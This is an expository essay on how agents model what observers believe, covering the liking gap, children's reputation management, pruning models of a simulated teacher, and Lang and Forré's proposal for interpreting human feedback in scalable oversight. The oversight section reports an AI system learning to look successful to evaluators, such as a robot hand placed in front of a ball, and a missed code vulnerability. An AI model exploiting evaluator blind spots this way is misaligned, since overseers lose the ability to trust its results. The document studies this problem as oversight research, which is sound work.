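People can misjudge whether others approve of them, as well as how much others notice them (the spotlight effect). In *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, Boothby and colleagues (2018) had pairs of strangers talk for about five minutes, then rate from 1 to 7 how much they liked their partner and how much they thought their partner liked them. Participants' liking for their partners averaged 5.82, while their estimates of how much their partners liked them averaged 5.17. Because every participant both gave and received ratings, the true averages for liking and being liked had to be equal, so participants must have underestimated, on average, how much their partners liked them.

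To test whether people had hidden their liking too well for others to detect, two research assistants watched videos of the conversations and judged how much each person liked the other. Their judgments predicted how much people liked their partners, but did not significantly predict how much people thought their partners liked them. Boothby and colleagues conclude that the conversations contained signals of liking that participants neglected.

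This conclusion is less secure than it sounds. The second relationship was weaker but still positive, and the researchers do not report a direct comparison of the two relationships. They give a p-value of 0.51 for the second, but the published test statistic implies about 0.15. With only 15 videos, the study may have failed to detect some signals that people were using.

In another experiment, people's most important thoughts about how their partner saw them were more negative than their thoughts about their partner. This difference statistically accounted for about a quarter of the liking gap. Boothby and colleagues argue that people compare their performance with how well they could have told a story or answered a question, but the listener has no such standard.

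Before a conversation, people at workshops on talking to strangers expected to find their partner more interesting than their partner would find them. Afterwards, their rating of their partner rose by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, but their estimate of how interesting their partner found them rose by only 0.39. This fits Kenny and DePaulo's finding that people distinguish quite well between others but not between others' views of them.

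People also seem to underestimate how positively others see their personalities. Elsaadawy and Carlson report this for most traits, both after a first meeting and in relationships where people know each other well. The researchers also attribute it to projection, because people tend to see themselves less favourably than others do.

The gap can eventually close. Boothby and colleagues followed first-year roommates at Yale and found the gap in September, October, December and February, but not in May. By then the students knew each other well, and they were also deciding whom to live with the following year, which may have forced them to say whom they liked.

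### Children who correct a particular person's opinion

Adults in these experiments knew little about how observers differed, but young children can act on such differences. In *Young children infer and manage what others think about them*, Asaba and Gweon (2022) examined how far children's behaviour in front of others reflects an understanding of what those people think of them. According to a summary by Katz, Kushnir and Tomasello (2023), even four-year-olds chose to demonstrate their abilities to someone who had earlier seen them fail.

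A related experiment, *Children selectively demonstrate their competence to a puppet* (Asaba, Li and colleagues, 2022), varied what the observer had seen. Four-year-olds failed to make a toy work in front of a puppet and later succeeded, with the puppet present for some children and absent for others. They selectively demonstrated their success when the puppet had missed it, provided that other people treated the puppet as an agent.

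A child who only projected her self-view would have no reason to do this. She knows that she can work the toy in both cases, so she would assume that the puppet knows it too. To see that the puppet needs a demonstration, she has to separate what she knows from what the puppet has had a chance to learn, just as the rescue robot has to account for the commander's map being out of date.

This need not take much memory or calculation. The child may remember only that this observer saw the failure and missed the success, without modelling how the observer reasons. She also has much clearer evidence than the adults did. She can easily see whether someone was in the room, while students in a group discussion had to infer differences in opinion from polite reactions.

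Two other findings make it less likely that the child wants to teach the puppet about the toy rather than change its opinion of her. In *Look, I can do it!* (Asaba and Gweon, 2018), young children gave up a chance to teach someone in order to demonstrate their own competence. Good and Shaw (2022) describe an experiment in which preschoolers won a game in private and then chose whom to tell. They preferred to tell someone who had seen them lose, rather than someone who had seen them win, and the news was about their own success rather than a toy. They may still have preferred to tell whoever would be more surprised, but even that requires some idea of what each person expects of them.

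Children also respond to who the observer is. Katz and colleagues describe a study in which three- and four-year-olds resisted temptation longer if they thought a classmate would find out how long they had waited, and longer still if they thought their teacher would. Katz and colleagues point out that the children may simply have expected a reward from the teacher. That would require a child to know what the teacher values, but not to have a detailed model of the teacher's opinion of the child.

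### Saving effort or avoiding rejection

The adults may make these errors because relying on their own view takes less effort than modeling each observer. The errors may also have emotional causes, such as a fear of rejection that makes people cautious about assuming that others like them.

Projection explains the spotlight effect better than caution does. Caution might lead people to exaggerate how many others notice an embarrassing shirt, but it does not explain why they exaggerate just as much with a shirt they like, or why they overrate how much their good points stood out in a discussion. Projection predicts errors in both directions, depending on what is on a person's mind. It also explains why students who badly wanted approval thought others saw them favourably.

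The liking gap is harder to attribute to projection alone, because it runs in only one direction. In the first of Boothby and colleagues' experiments, the gap was 1.14 points among the shyest third of participants, 0.55 in the middle third and a non-significant 0.25 among the least shy. This seems to support an emotional cause, though shy people may also have a harsher view of themselves to project. Sensitivity to rejection, which is closer to what the caution theory describes, made no significant difference, but with about 30 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

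Caution also explains people's actions more easily than their beliefs. If a rejected invitation would hurt three times as much as an accepted one would please, inviting someone is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above 75%. A person could follow that rule and still estimate accurately how much others like her. For caution to produce the liking gap, it has to distort the estimate itself, perhaps by making signs of disapproval more memorable.

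Evidence from children gives some support to this. In *The Development of the Liking Gap*, Wolf, Nafe and Tomasello (2021) had pairs of children who did not know each other build a tower together for five minutes. They analysed 241 children aged 4 to 11. Four-year-olds showed no liking gap, but children at every later age did, and the gap grew with age. How much children liked their partners did not change with age, so the gap presumably grew because older children thought their partners liked them less.

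Wolf and colleagues connect this with concern about reputation, which they say reliably appears at about five. Yet the four-year-olds already seemed to care what the puppet thought of their ability. Children may worry about seeming incompetent before they worry about being disliked. The result at age four is also uncertain, since it rests on 35 children. Projection could produce the same pattern if children become more critical of themselves as they grow up, and the study did not measure how they saw themselves.

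Both readings can be right. Worry may make people judge their own performance harshly, and projection may then lead them to believe others judge it the same way. Boothby and colleagues give a similar account and add that dwelling on mistakes can help people do better next time. On their view, the error comes from using this self-criticism to estimate someone else's opinion.

Whether people project to save effort is much less clear. None of these experiments measured how hard people thought about an observer, so none can test a formal rule for trading accuracy against effort. Boothby and colleagues came closest when they offered half of the Yale students a $100 bonus for the most accurate estimates of how much their suite mates liked them. The bonus made no significant difference, which the researchers take as evidence that people had been reporting their real beliefs. But they offered it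 only in the May survey, when the liking gap had already disappeared, so there was little error left for extra effort to correct.

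## How many models to keep: a simulated bully and his teacher

The students who assumed that everyone saw them the same way were using one observer model for many people. An artificial agent usually has as many models as its programmer wrote, and the programmer may not know how many it needs. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) describes how an agent can work out the number from its own goals.

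One example is a teacher who wants to keep order in class. It helps her to know which pupils dislike each other. If she is also planning a picnic, she may want to know who prefers pizza to hamburgers. She could keep track of their taste in music too, but that would give her more to remember and hardly improve her decisions.

### The bully and his 66 candidates

The main test is a simulated classroom with a bully, his victim, an onlooking pupil and a teacher. The bully decides whether to pick on the victim, and the onlooker decides whether to laugh. The teacher can then do nothing, or she can scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class, so she has seven options.

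The bully wants power for himself, less power for the victim, and the onlooker's approval. Punishment reduces his power. The teacher cares about the power of all three pupils. A fair teacher weights them equally, while one who favors the victim gives the victim more weight. The bully doesn't know her weights, so each possible set of weights is a candidate model of her.

The weights add up to 1. If each is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible models of the teacher. Steps of 0.01 would give 5,151, and steps of 0.5 only six. Pynadath and Marsella doubt that real bullies keep 66 models of their teachers, and think that even six may be more than a bully needs.

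To predict what a candidate would do, the bully considers the choice from her side. She needs a reaction for each of four situations, because he may or may not pick on the victim and the onlooker may or may not laugh. With seven options in each, she has 7^4, or 2,401, possible policies. For each policy, he works out how he and the onlooker would respond, and he assumes that she will choose the policy with the best outcome for her. He then chooses his best response to that policy.

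The number of models of the teacher matters because the bully's policy has to give an action for each one. With two actions to choose from, he has 2^66 possible policies (about 74 billion billion) if he keeps 66 models, but only 32 if he keeps five.

### Three tests for merging models

The simplest test compares behaviour. The bully goes through the candidates one at a time and works out each one's policy. If a model he has already kept leads to the same policy, he drops the new candidate.

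The utility test drops a candidate if confusing her with a kept model would not harm him. For a candidate m and a kept model m′, he calculates

loss = u(right) − u(wrong)

where u(right) is his expected utility if the teacher is m and he knows it, and u(wrong) is his expected utility if the teacher is m but he thinks she is m′. He drops m if the loss is zero or less. A loss below zero means that the mistake leaves him better off. This can happen when the other agent is also wrong about him, though Pynadath and Marsella think such a gain is unlikely to last once the other agent learns more.

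The threshold test works in the same way but also allows a small loss, such as 10% of his expected utility.

Pynadath and Marsella applied the tests to 66 types of bully, whose own weights also varied in steps of 0.1. The table shows how many types needed each number of models.

| Test | 1 model | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 58 |
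| No loss of utility | 0 | 11 | 8 | 47 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 10% | 7 | 45 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 25% | 16 | 44 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 50% | 29 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 100% | 52 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour test alone removed more than 90% of the models. Across all 4,356 combinations of bully and teacher, the teacher chose only eight of her 2,401 policies. Most of the others make no sense for her. For example, every bully prefers not to be punished, so she would never choose a policy that punishes him for leaving the victim alone but not for picking on the victim.

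Seven types of bully needed only one model if they accepted a loss of up to 10%, so they did not need to model the teacher's differences. One type still needed four models with an accepted loss of up to 25%. Fourteen types needed two models even at 100%, because using the wrong one would have given them negative utility.

Some bullies still need three or four models after the utility test, although a bully has only two actions and might be expected to need just one model for each. This is presumably because the onlooker in this simulation shares the bully's model of the teacher. A wrong model can then change both what the bully does and whether the onlooker laughs, which gives four possible combinations.

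### Why the answer depends on the bully

A bully who only wants to hurt the victim doesn't care whether the teacher punishes him, so he can merge models of her that differ only on that point. But he has to know whether she would punish the onlooker, because the onlooker's laughter also hurts the victim. A bully who cares about his own power needs to know whether she will punish him.

Bullies who cared more about the onlooker's approval gained less from extra models of the teacher. Pynadath and Marsella say sorting bullies this way fits psychological research that distinguishes aggressive children by their goals. They suggest comparing the simulated bullies' models with experimental data. Their approach also implies that pupils in the same class should model the same teacher differently. A well-behaved pupil might ignore her punishments and keep track of her lesson plans.

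The behaviour test can drop too much if an agent cares about what others think as well as what they do. A teacher may prefer being liked to being feared, even if her pupils obey her either way. Similarly, the reward of an agent in an observer-aware decision process depends directly on the observer's belief. Two beliefs that lead the observer to act identically may still give such an agent different rewards, so it should use the utility test.

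### Two limits

The bully has to work out what each candidate model of the teacher would do before he can drop it. For 66 candidates with 2,401 policies each, this means evaluating about 158,000 policies. The utility test also requires his best response to each candidate. He saves computation only later, when he updates his beliefs and plans with a few models instead of 66. Pynadath and Marsella say that in their simulation the computation for updating and planning grows exponentially with the number of models, so the saving can be large.

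They suggest shortcuts, such as comparing a candidate only with those that have similar weights, or checking only some of the situations in her policy. These reduce the number of comparisons, but the bully still has to work out at least part of every candidate's policy. He also has to repeat the utility test if his goals change. No test can add a model that was missing from the start, such as one of a teacher who mainly wants a quiet classroom.

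The other limit, which matters more for second-order beliefs, is that the bully assumes the teacher already knows his true weights. The 66 candidate models of her therefore differ in what she wants, and none gives her a mistaken view of him. When the experiment removes some of these models, it doesn't remove any estimates of what she believes about him.

### Applying the tests to what the teacher thinks of him

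The same tests can work on such estimates, as an invented example shows. Suppose the bully is thinking of throwing the victim's bag over a fence. The teacher won't see who did it, so her reaction will depend on how likely she thinks he is to be a bully. He considers 11 possible values for her belief, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. At 20% or below she would do nothing, from 30% to 60% she would scold him, and at 70% or above she would punish him. The behaviour test reduces the 11 estimates to three, one for each reaction.

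Throwing the bag is worth 10 to the bully if the teacher does nothing, 9 if she scolds him and −2 if she punishes him. Leaving it alone is worth 6, so he should throw it unless she would punish him. The utility test merges the estimates that lead her to do nothing with those that lead her to scold him, which leaves two groups.

Another bully values throwing a bag at only 6.3. He should throw it only if the teacher would do nothing, and even then he gains just 0.3. If he always assumes that she will punish him, he loses less than 5% at worst, so with a threshold of 10% he needs only one estimate.

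But it has to be the right one, because if he always assumed that she would do nothing, he would throw the bag and get −5.7 whenever she punished him. The published procedure keeps whichever estimate it considers first. He keeps one estimate if he starts at 100% and works down, but two if he starts at 0% and works up, because throwing the bag when she would scold him gives him 5.3 instead of 6, a loss of almost 12%.

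The bully also has to look beyond the teacher's next reaction. She would scold him today whether her belief is 30% or 60%. Suppose a second incident doubles the odds she gives to his being a bully. Her belief would rise either from 30% to 46%, and she would scold him again, or from 60% to 75%, and she would punish him. If he had merged the two estimates after comparing only today's reactions, he could not predict this difference.

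### Behavioural equivalence in nested models

Comparing reactions over several steps is standard in interactive POMDPs, the models in which an agent represents other agents' changing beliefs. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, credit Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz with introducing behavioural equivalence there in 2006. The diagrams in the title are a graphical version of interactive POMDPs. Two models m and m′ of another agent are behaviourally equivalent if

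OPT(m) = OPT(m′)

where OPT gives the agent's best plan, including what it will do after each possible observation.

In the tiger game, suppose one player thinks the other puts the chance that the tiger is behind the left door at 1%, 5% or 50%. In all three cases, the other player will listen first. After a growl from the right, he will open the left door if he started at 1% or 5%, but listen again if he started at 50%. In Zeng and Doshi's example, the whole plan is the same for 1% and 5%, so the first player needs to keep only one of those two models.

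She must also combine their probabilities. If she gave the three beliefs probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, she can drop the 5% belief and give the 1% belief their combined probability of 0.5. Zeng and Doshi prove that this merging never changes her best plan. It can also reduce an infinite set of beliefs to a finite one, because players with a limited number of moves have only a limited number of plans.

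Without merging, the number of models grows quickly. In the two-player tiger game, the other player can make six different observations at each step, so one model can become 216 after three steps. Zeng and Doshi's method uses the plans to predict which updates would only duplicate behaviour already covered, and skips them.

They also tried merging all models that prescribe the same action at the current step. In the tiger game, this leaves at most three groups, because a player can only open the left door, open the right door or listen. The method would merge all three beliefs in the example, even though the 50% belief leads to a different second move. It is therefore approximate in general, but Zeng and Doshi identify conditions under which it still gives the best plan.

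The exact methods have the same limit as the bully's tests, because the player has to solve all the initial models to find out which are equivalent. Zeng and Doshi reduce this work by skipping models whose beliefs are close to those of a model already solved. This was about ten times faster than an earlier clustering method in their experiments, with a similar loss in plan quality. In *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models*, Zeng, Doshi and colleagues compare only part of each plan, since a full plan grows exponentially with the number of steps.

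### Starting with a simple model

An agent can avoid solving every model in advance by starting with a simple one and replacing it only if its predictions are poor. Pöppel and Kopp (2018), in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind for Explaining Behavior*, tested this on people who steered a character through mazes. A "satisficing" model is one that is good enough for its purpose.

Each person got six mazes, two under each of three conditions. In the first condition, they could see the whole maze and the exit they had to reach. In the second, they saw four exits that looked identical and had to find the one with a particular colour, but they could see an exit's colour only when nothing blocked their view. In the third, they knew where their exit was but could see only three squares around them. The program had to predict people's moves and infer their goals without being given what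 they knew.

The full model allowed for people who didn't know which exit was which, didn't know the maze, or both. The simplest model assumed that they knew everything, and two others each allowed for one kind of ignorance. The program measured how badly a model predicted a move by its surprise:

surprise = −log P(move)

With natural logarithms, a move to which the model assigned a 50% probability adds 0.7 to the total, and a move to which it assigned 5% adds 3.0. The program began with the simplest model. If that model's total surprise exceeded 20, the program compared all three simple models and switched to the one with the lowest total. It then raised the threshold by 50% to avoid switching back and forth.

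The study had 122 participants, who completed 687 runs. In the table, lower surprise means better predictions, and times are relative to the simplest model's.

| Model of the person | Average surprise | Time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 43.7 | 553 |
| Knows everything | 47.8 | 1 |
| Knows the maze, maybe not the exits | 49.0 | 5 |
| Knows the exits, maybe not the maze | 45.6 | 24 |
| Switching between the three simple models | 34.2 | 26 |

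Switching predicted people's moves better than the full model and took about a twentieth of the time. The full model spreads probability over more explanations, so each gets less. Pöppel and Kopp suggest that switching also beat the specialised models because people vary. Some people who didn't know the maze took the best route anyway, by luck or because they had few alternatives, so a model built on the false assumption that they knew everything predicted them well.

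The full model was fast enough for this task, however. Going by the published timings, it took about 0.04 seconds per move, while people took about 0.59 seconds. It was also already much simplified. There are about 1.85 × 10^78 ways to place walls in a maze of 260 squares, too many for the program to consider, so it assumed that people who didn't know the maze treated every unseen square as open.

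Like the bully simulation, this study modelled what people know about the world rather than what they think of the modeller. But the rescue robot could use a similar rule. It could assume that the commander shares its map until she does something surprising, such as sending a crew towards the blocked corridor, and only then consider what she might be missing. If she only watches, though, the robot will see nothing surprising and will go on assuming that she understands its route.

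### Putting a price on information

The bully's tests measure what he loses by dropping a model, but not whether that loss is worth the computation he saves. Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023), in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, put both in one formula:

U′ = (1 − λ)U − λC

U is the best expected reward an agent could get by using what it stores about others. C is the entropy of that information, roughly the number of bits needed to store it. λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much C counts against U.

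Suppose a detailed model has a utility of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, and a rough one has a utility of 0.6 and a cost of 0.2. If λ is 0.2, the detailed model scores 0.56 and the rough one 0.44. If λ is 0.5, they score 0.05 and 0.20. The rough model scores higher whenever λ is above one third.

In Taylor-Davies and Lucas's simulations, a learner chose whom to copy on a grid where each agent preferred some squares to others. It did best by copying agents whose preferences were similar to its own. When it stored one average preference for a whole block of squares, it needed less information but was worse at choosing whom to copy. Whether the saving was worthwhile depended on λ.

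The learner could also remember only which group each agent belonged to. With four equally common groups, this takes two bits per agent, plus the space to store each group's average preferences. Storing individual preferences was always at least as good as storing groups when λ was low, and never better when λ was high. At values in between, storing groups worked best when the members of each group were alike.

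A designer can't work out from the formula what λ should be. Taylor-Davies and Lucas rescaled reward and cost to run from 0 to 1, so their values of λ can't be applied directly to other tasks. Entropy combines the costs of learning about others and storing what one learns, but it leaves out the cost of planning. They describe the work as a preliminary step.

Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, instead set a fixed limit on how much information an observer can use. In their simulation, the observer predicts which of three boxes another agent, the actor, will open to find an item. They look for the representation Z that does the following:

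maximise I(Y; Z | S), subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

Here C is the limit, not a cost. Y is the box the actor chooses, S is where the item really is, and X is the evidence about what the actor saw. The quantity I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The best representation therefore adds as much as possible to what the observer can already predict from the item's real location.

In the main example, the actor has a 20% chance of seeing someone hide the item, and the item has a 5% chance of later being moved to a random box without the actor seeing. An observer with little capacity does best to record only whether the actor knows where the item is. The observer expects an actor who knows to open the right box, and one who doesn't to open any of them. With more capacity, the observer also records where the actor thinks the item is, but mostly when someone has moved it.

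The simpler strategy works because false beliefs are rare in this simulation and the observer already knows where the item is. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies counted that knowledge towards the observer's limited capacity too, the strategy no longer emerged. The strategy also fails when someone takes the item out and puts it back in the same box, because the observer stops treating the actor as knowing where it is. Its predictions are then worse than those of an observer with no capacity, which leans towards the item's real location. Monkeys and chimpanzees have made similar errors in experiments.

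This approach gives little weight to errors that rarely matter, whereas the bully's tests ignore how likely each teacher is. If confusing two teachers would reduce his utility by 50% but one of them appears only once in 100 times, the average loss is about half a percent. With a threshold of 25%, he would still keep both models.

A robot could use the simpler strategy by marking which entries on its own map the commander knows, which would take less memory than keeping a second map. But for the blocked corridor, the marks would show only that she doesn't know about the rubble, not that she believes the corridor is open, so the robot could not predict the route she expects. The strategy suits a world in which people's beliefs are usually either true or missing. When a robot keeps finding changes to a shared map, the commander's beliefs are often false.

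### How deep to reason

The effort of reasoning can also limit how many levels of "I think that she thinks" a person considers. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) model players of unfamiliar games as if they weighed the effort of each further step of reasoning against its benefit. The effort depends on how sophisticated the player is, and the benefit depends on the game's payoffs.

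Suppose the first three steps cost a player 1, 3 and 6, and each step is worth 4 to her. She stops after two. If higher stakes make each step worth 8, she takes the third as well. *The Theory of Mind Utility* has a similar rule for adding levels, but with a fixed penalty for each.

A player's choice also depends on how deeply she thinks her opponent reasons. If she thinks he reasons only one step ahead, she will respond to that, even if she could go further. A simple move could therefore reflect either the limit of her own reasoning or her belief about his. To separate these explanations, Alaoui and Penta ran an experiment that varied people's beliefs about payoffs and opponents, and they report that the results strongly supported their model. An observed agent may likewise stop at a certain level because the next would take too much effort, or because it thinks the observer doesn't reason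 that far.

### The cost of deciding how much to model

An obvious objection to all of this is that an agent has to estimate how useful a richer model would be before deciding whether to build it, and that estimate takes effort too. The bully has to solve every model to find out which ones he can ignore. Deciding first whether that is worthwhile takes another calculation, and so on without end.

One reply is to remove unnecessary models in advance. If this takes an hour and saves a second on every decision, it takes 3,600 decisions to make up the hour. This is reasonable for a robot that will do the same job for years, but not for one that meets a new kind of observer every day or often changes its goals.

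Quillien and Taylor-Davies reply that evolution, development or learning has approximately solved the optimisation problem for people, who only have to follow the resulting strategy. This answers the objection for people, but a newly built robot has no such history. Its designers have to provide the computation for the optimisation, or enough training to replace it.

Economists have raised the related problem that the value of thinking further may not be well defined, because it is hard to say what a thought is worth before having it. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) identifies the properties a person's reasoning must have if her decision to stop thinking is to look like a comparison of costs and benefits. In a working paper with the same title, Penta and Alaoui call these properties "weak and intuitive". A person's reasoning can have them without her calculating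 anything. They don't cover every case. For example, people who choke under pressure may do worse when more is at stake. The account also describes how people stop thinking, so it doesn't tell a designer when a robot should stop.

Switching between models is the most practical option because the agent can measure how surprising each move is with little computation beyond what its predictions already require. Pöppel and Kopp's timings include the time spent deciding when to switch. When people knew everything and the simplest model was right, switching took 9.5 times as long as using that model alone, while the full model took 758 times as long. Comparing more models would take longer, so Pöppel and Kopp suggest trying them in order of complexity instead of all at once. A designer still has to set the threshold for surprise. Pöppel and Kopp based theirs on some of the runs in which people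 knew everything, and found that a range of other values gave stable results.

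## Interpreting feedback from people who misjudge an AI system

The agents described so far use a model of the observer to choose what to do or say. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) use one to interpret the observer's feedback on the agent. They consider a system that learns from people's feedback what they value. Companies train language models in a similar way through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs they judge to be good.

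Learning from feedback goes wrong if people are mistaken about what the system did. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good feedback. A system that takes this feedback at face value learns that people like to see a hand in front of a ball. If it knew what they believed, it could learn that they like to see the hand grasp the ball.

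### Features, beliefs and values

In earlier work, Lang and others represented the evaluator's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré now consider this unrealistic, because people don't think that way and nobody could write such a belief down. They assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security vulnerability.

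Their human belief model has four parts:

- Ω is the set of features that the evaluator cares about.
- λ, the ontology, gives how strongly each feature is really present in each possible run, where a run is the full record of what the system did.
- ε, the feature belief function, gives how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present, based on what she observes.
- V is the set of values she might have, given what the designer already knows about her.

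Her values are a list of weights, R, with one weight for each feature. The true value of a run ξ is

G(ξ) = sum over features of λ(ξ) × R

and her feedback on an observation o is

G_O(o) = sum over features of ε(o) × R

The weights are the same in both formulas, so her feedback is wrong only where she is wrong about the features. Given the four parts of the model and her feedback, the system has to find weights that give the right G. The observer model here is ε, which represents the system's second-order belief about what she thinks it did.

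### A vulnerability that the evaluator misses

An invented example shows how a system can misread feedback without such a model. Suppose an evaluator gives a valid program 3 points and takes off 5 for a vulnerability. She scores three valid programs:

| Program | Has a vulnerability | She notices it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | – | 3 |
| B | yes | no | 3 |
| C | yes | yes | −2 |

Suppose the system has only the scores for A and B. If it assumes she notices everything, it calculates from A that validity is worth 3, and from B that a vulnerability makes no difference. If it accounts for her missing the vulnerability in B, it treats that score as a second score for a safe program. It then has no estimate of how much she minds vulnerabilities, which is better than a wrong one because the designer can ask her for more feedback.

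With the belief model, the system uses the score for C to find the weight for vulnerabilities, subtracting 3 from −2 to get the correct value of −5. Without the model, B and C have the same features but different scores. Least squares, a standard method, would fit both with their average of 0.5 and give vulnerabilities a weight of −2.5. The system would then rank a valid but vulnerable program above no program, which is worth 0, although the evaluator would give the vulnerable program −2 if she understood it.

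Lang and Forré's own example, with four features and five programs, works the same way. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in one program. The system can still learn her values without correcting her mistake, as long as it knows about the mistake and has her score for another program in which she does notice a vulnerability.

### When her values remain ambiguous

Several sets of weights may fit the same feedback. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of differences between the true G and every G that fits, and they prove that it equals

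Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here E maps a set of weights to feedback on every observation, and Λ maps the same weights to the true value of every run. The kernel, ker(E), contains every change to the weights that leaves all the feedback the same. Intersecting it with V removes the changes that the designer has ruled out, and Λ maps the remaining changes to differences in the value of runs.

With only programs A and B, the system can change the weight of vulnerabilities without changing any predicted score. This matters because changing the weight changes the value of every vulnerable program. If the system could never write a vulnerable program, the ambiguity would be zero even though the weight would still be unknown.

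Lang and Forré call a model complete if the ambiguity is zero. The ambiguity is zero if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in her observations. This condition is also necessary when V allows any weights. The evaluator has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, but she doesn't have to understand everything.

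In another of their examples, a child called Alice scores four stories, and the system knows which features she sees in each:

- rule-breaking + moral lessons = −3
- non-linear storytelling + moral lessons = 1
- scariness + moral lessons = 0
- 3 × non-linear storytelling + 2 × moral lessons = 4

The second and fourth scores give weights of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four scores are therefore enough to predict how much Alice will like any story, if only these features matter to her. If she never scored the scary story, the system would need another way to find the weight for scariness, such as the designer knowing in advance that it is always the opposite of the weight for moral lessons.

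The calculation is this easy because Alice gives exact scores and her values are additive. If she liked scary stories only when they had a moral, no set of weights would describe her values. Lang and Forré acknowledge this limit and suggest extending the theory to values that aren't additive.

### Covering the evaluator's model with a richer one

A designer will rarely know exactly which features an evaluator uses. A model with a single feature, "goodness", always fits, whatever the evaluator's values are, because it specifies how much goodness each run has and how much she sees in it. But the designer can't write this model down without already knowing her values, and a belief model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the values it helps to find.

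Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. Let M be the evaluator's true model and M̂ the designer's. M̂ covers M if, for every set of weights R in V, there is a set R̂ in V̂ such that

Λ̂(R̂) = Λ(R) and Ê(R̂) = E(R)

M̂ covers M if, for any values the evaluator might have under M, some single set of weights in M̂ reproduces both the true value of every run and all her feedback. If M̂ covers M and is complete, then provably every R̂ in V̂ that fits her feedback also gives the true G. The system can then learn her values without knowing M.

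The drawback is that M̂ is always at least as ambiguous as M. Suppose that the evaluator treats all vulnerabilities alike, but the designer's model has separate features for memory errors and leaked passwords. The designer's model covers hers, because giving both features a weight of −5 reproduces all her scores and values. But if the vulnerability in program C is a memory error, the designer can infer only the weight of memory errors from her score for C. The weight of leaked passwords stays unknown until the evaluator scores a program in which she notices a leaked password.

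Using too few features is worse, because a model with a single feature for vulnerabilities can't represent an evaluator who minds leaked passwords more than memory errors. The simulated bully could merge models of his teacher when the differences between them didn't affect him, but a system still learning someone's values can't yet tell which differences matter to her. A richer model also can't make up for uninformative feedback, because feedback that leaves the true model ambiguous leaves every covering model ambiguous too.

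A designer can sometimes avoid the extra ambiguity by restricting V̂. If he knows that the evaluator minds all vulnerabilities equally, he can require the two weights to be equal, which makes his model no more ambiguous than hers.

Lang and Forré give the example of a hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so she can't tell the height of the hand or the button. Rotating or mirroring the scene makes no difference to her, but the designer's model has a separate weight for each of the 16 arrangements of hand and button. Her feedback is then consistent with rewarding pressing when the hand is just above the button and penalising it equally when the hand is just below. She can't tell these cases apart, so the reward and the penalty cancel out in her feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the designer requires rotated and mirrored scenes to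 have the same weights.

### Taking the model from a foundation model

To get a rich enough model in practice, Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4. As it processes a text or a video, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and each of these can serve as a feature. The proposal has three steps:

1. Run an adapted version of the foundation model, one that understands no more than the evaluator does, on what she saw.
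2. Find the weighted sum of its activations that best predicts her feedback.
3. Apply the same weights to the activations of the original model when it processes the full record of a run. The result is the estimate of G.

This approach requires a linear translation from a model's activations to the evaluator's features, though nobody has to list those features. The same translation must recover the true features from the original model's activations and her beliefs about those features from the adapted model's. Lang and Forré find this plausible partly because sparse autoencoders already translate activations linearly into concepts people can understand. The original model must also be very capable. If the evaluator cares whether a proof is correct, for example, the model must be able to tell.

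It is much less clear how to make the adapted version. If the evaluator simply lacks information, as the rescue commander does when her cameras cover only the doorways, the designer can give the same foundation model only what the evaluator saw. This is almost ordinary RLHF, except that the system never learns from a fuller view than the evaluator's.

If a human evaluator has the information but doesn't understand it, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or training it further to do so. They also suggest using an earlier version of the model, saved partway through training, which might have the same blind spots as a person.

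Lang and Forré call this simulation of the evaluator's beliefs the most precarious assumption in the proposal. It is precarious because a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its activations. They cite research in which a model's activations showed whether a statement was true even when the model's answer was false. They also cite a more encouraging result, in which the activations of a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments helped to predict their brain activity.

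An earlier version of the model may miss different things than a person would. It might overlook a vulnerability because it hasn't learned the programming language well, while a human reviewer might overlook one because she is tired. The earlier version might also represent the same feature with different activations, in which case the weights from the second step would not carry over to the third.

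Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, provide some evidence on what activations contain. They made videos of two characters who move between three rooms and can't see through closed doors. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of two models that process video, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. Classifiers trained on activations from many parts of the models could tell whether a statement matched a character's belief, even when it was false. For some parts, the classifiers could also distinguish the character's view from the true state of the rooms.

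So models can represent a mistaken belief linearly, at least in a very simple world. This may also be a problem for the proposal, because if the adapted model represents both what is true and what the evaluator believes, the second step might find weights that track whether she thinks a run is good. Those weights, applied to the original model, would estimate her opinion of the run rather than its value to her.

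The proposal could also need a lot of feedback. If a model has 4,096 activations that vary independently, the system needs scores for at least 4,096 different observations to find all the weights, compared with four for Alice. In RLHF, people usually compare two outputs instead of scoring each one, which reveals their values only up to an added constant. The constant would not matter if the activations always added up to the same total, but they usually don't, so Lang and Forré's guarantee does not hold. They have not tested the proposal and recommend starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known.

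### Can a language model stand in for an observer?

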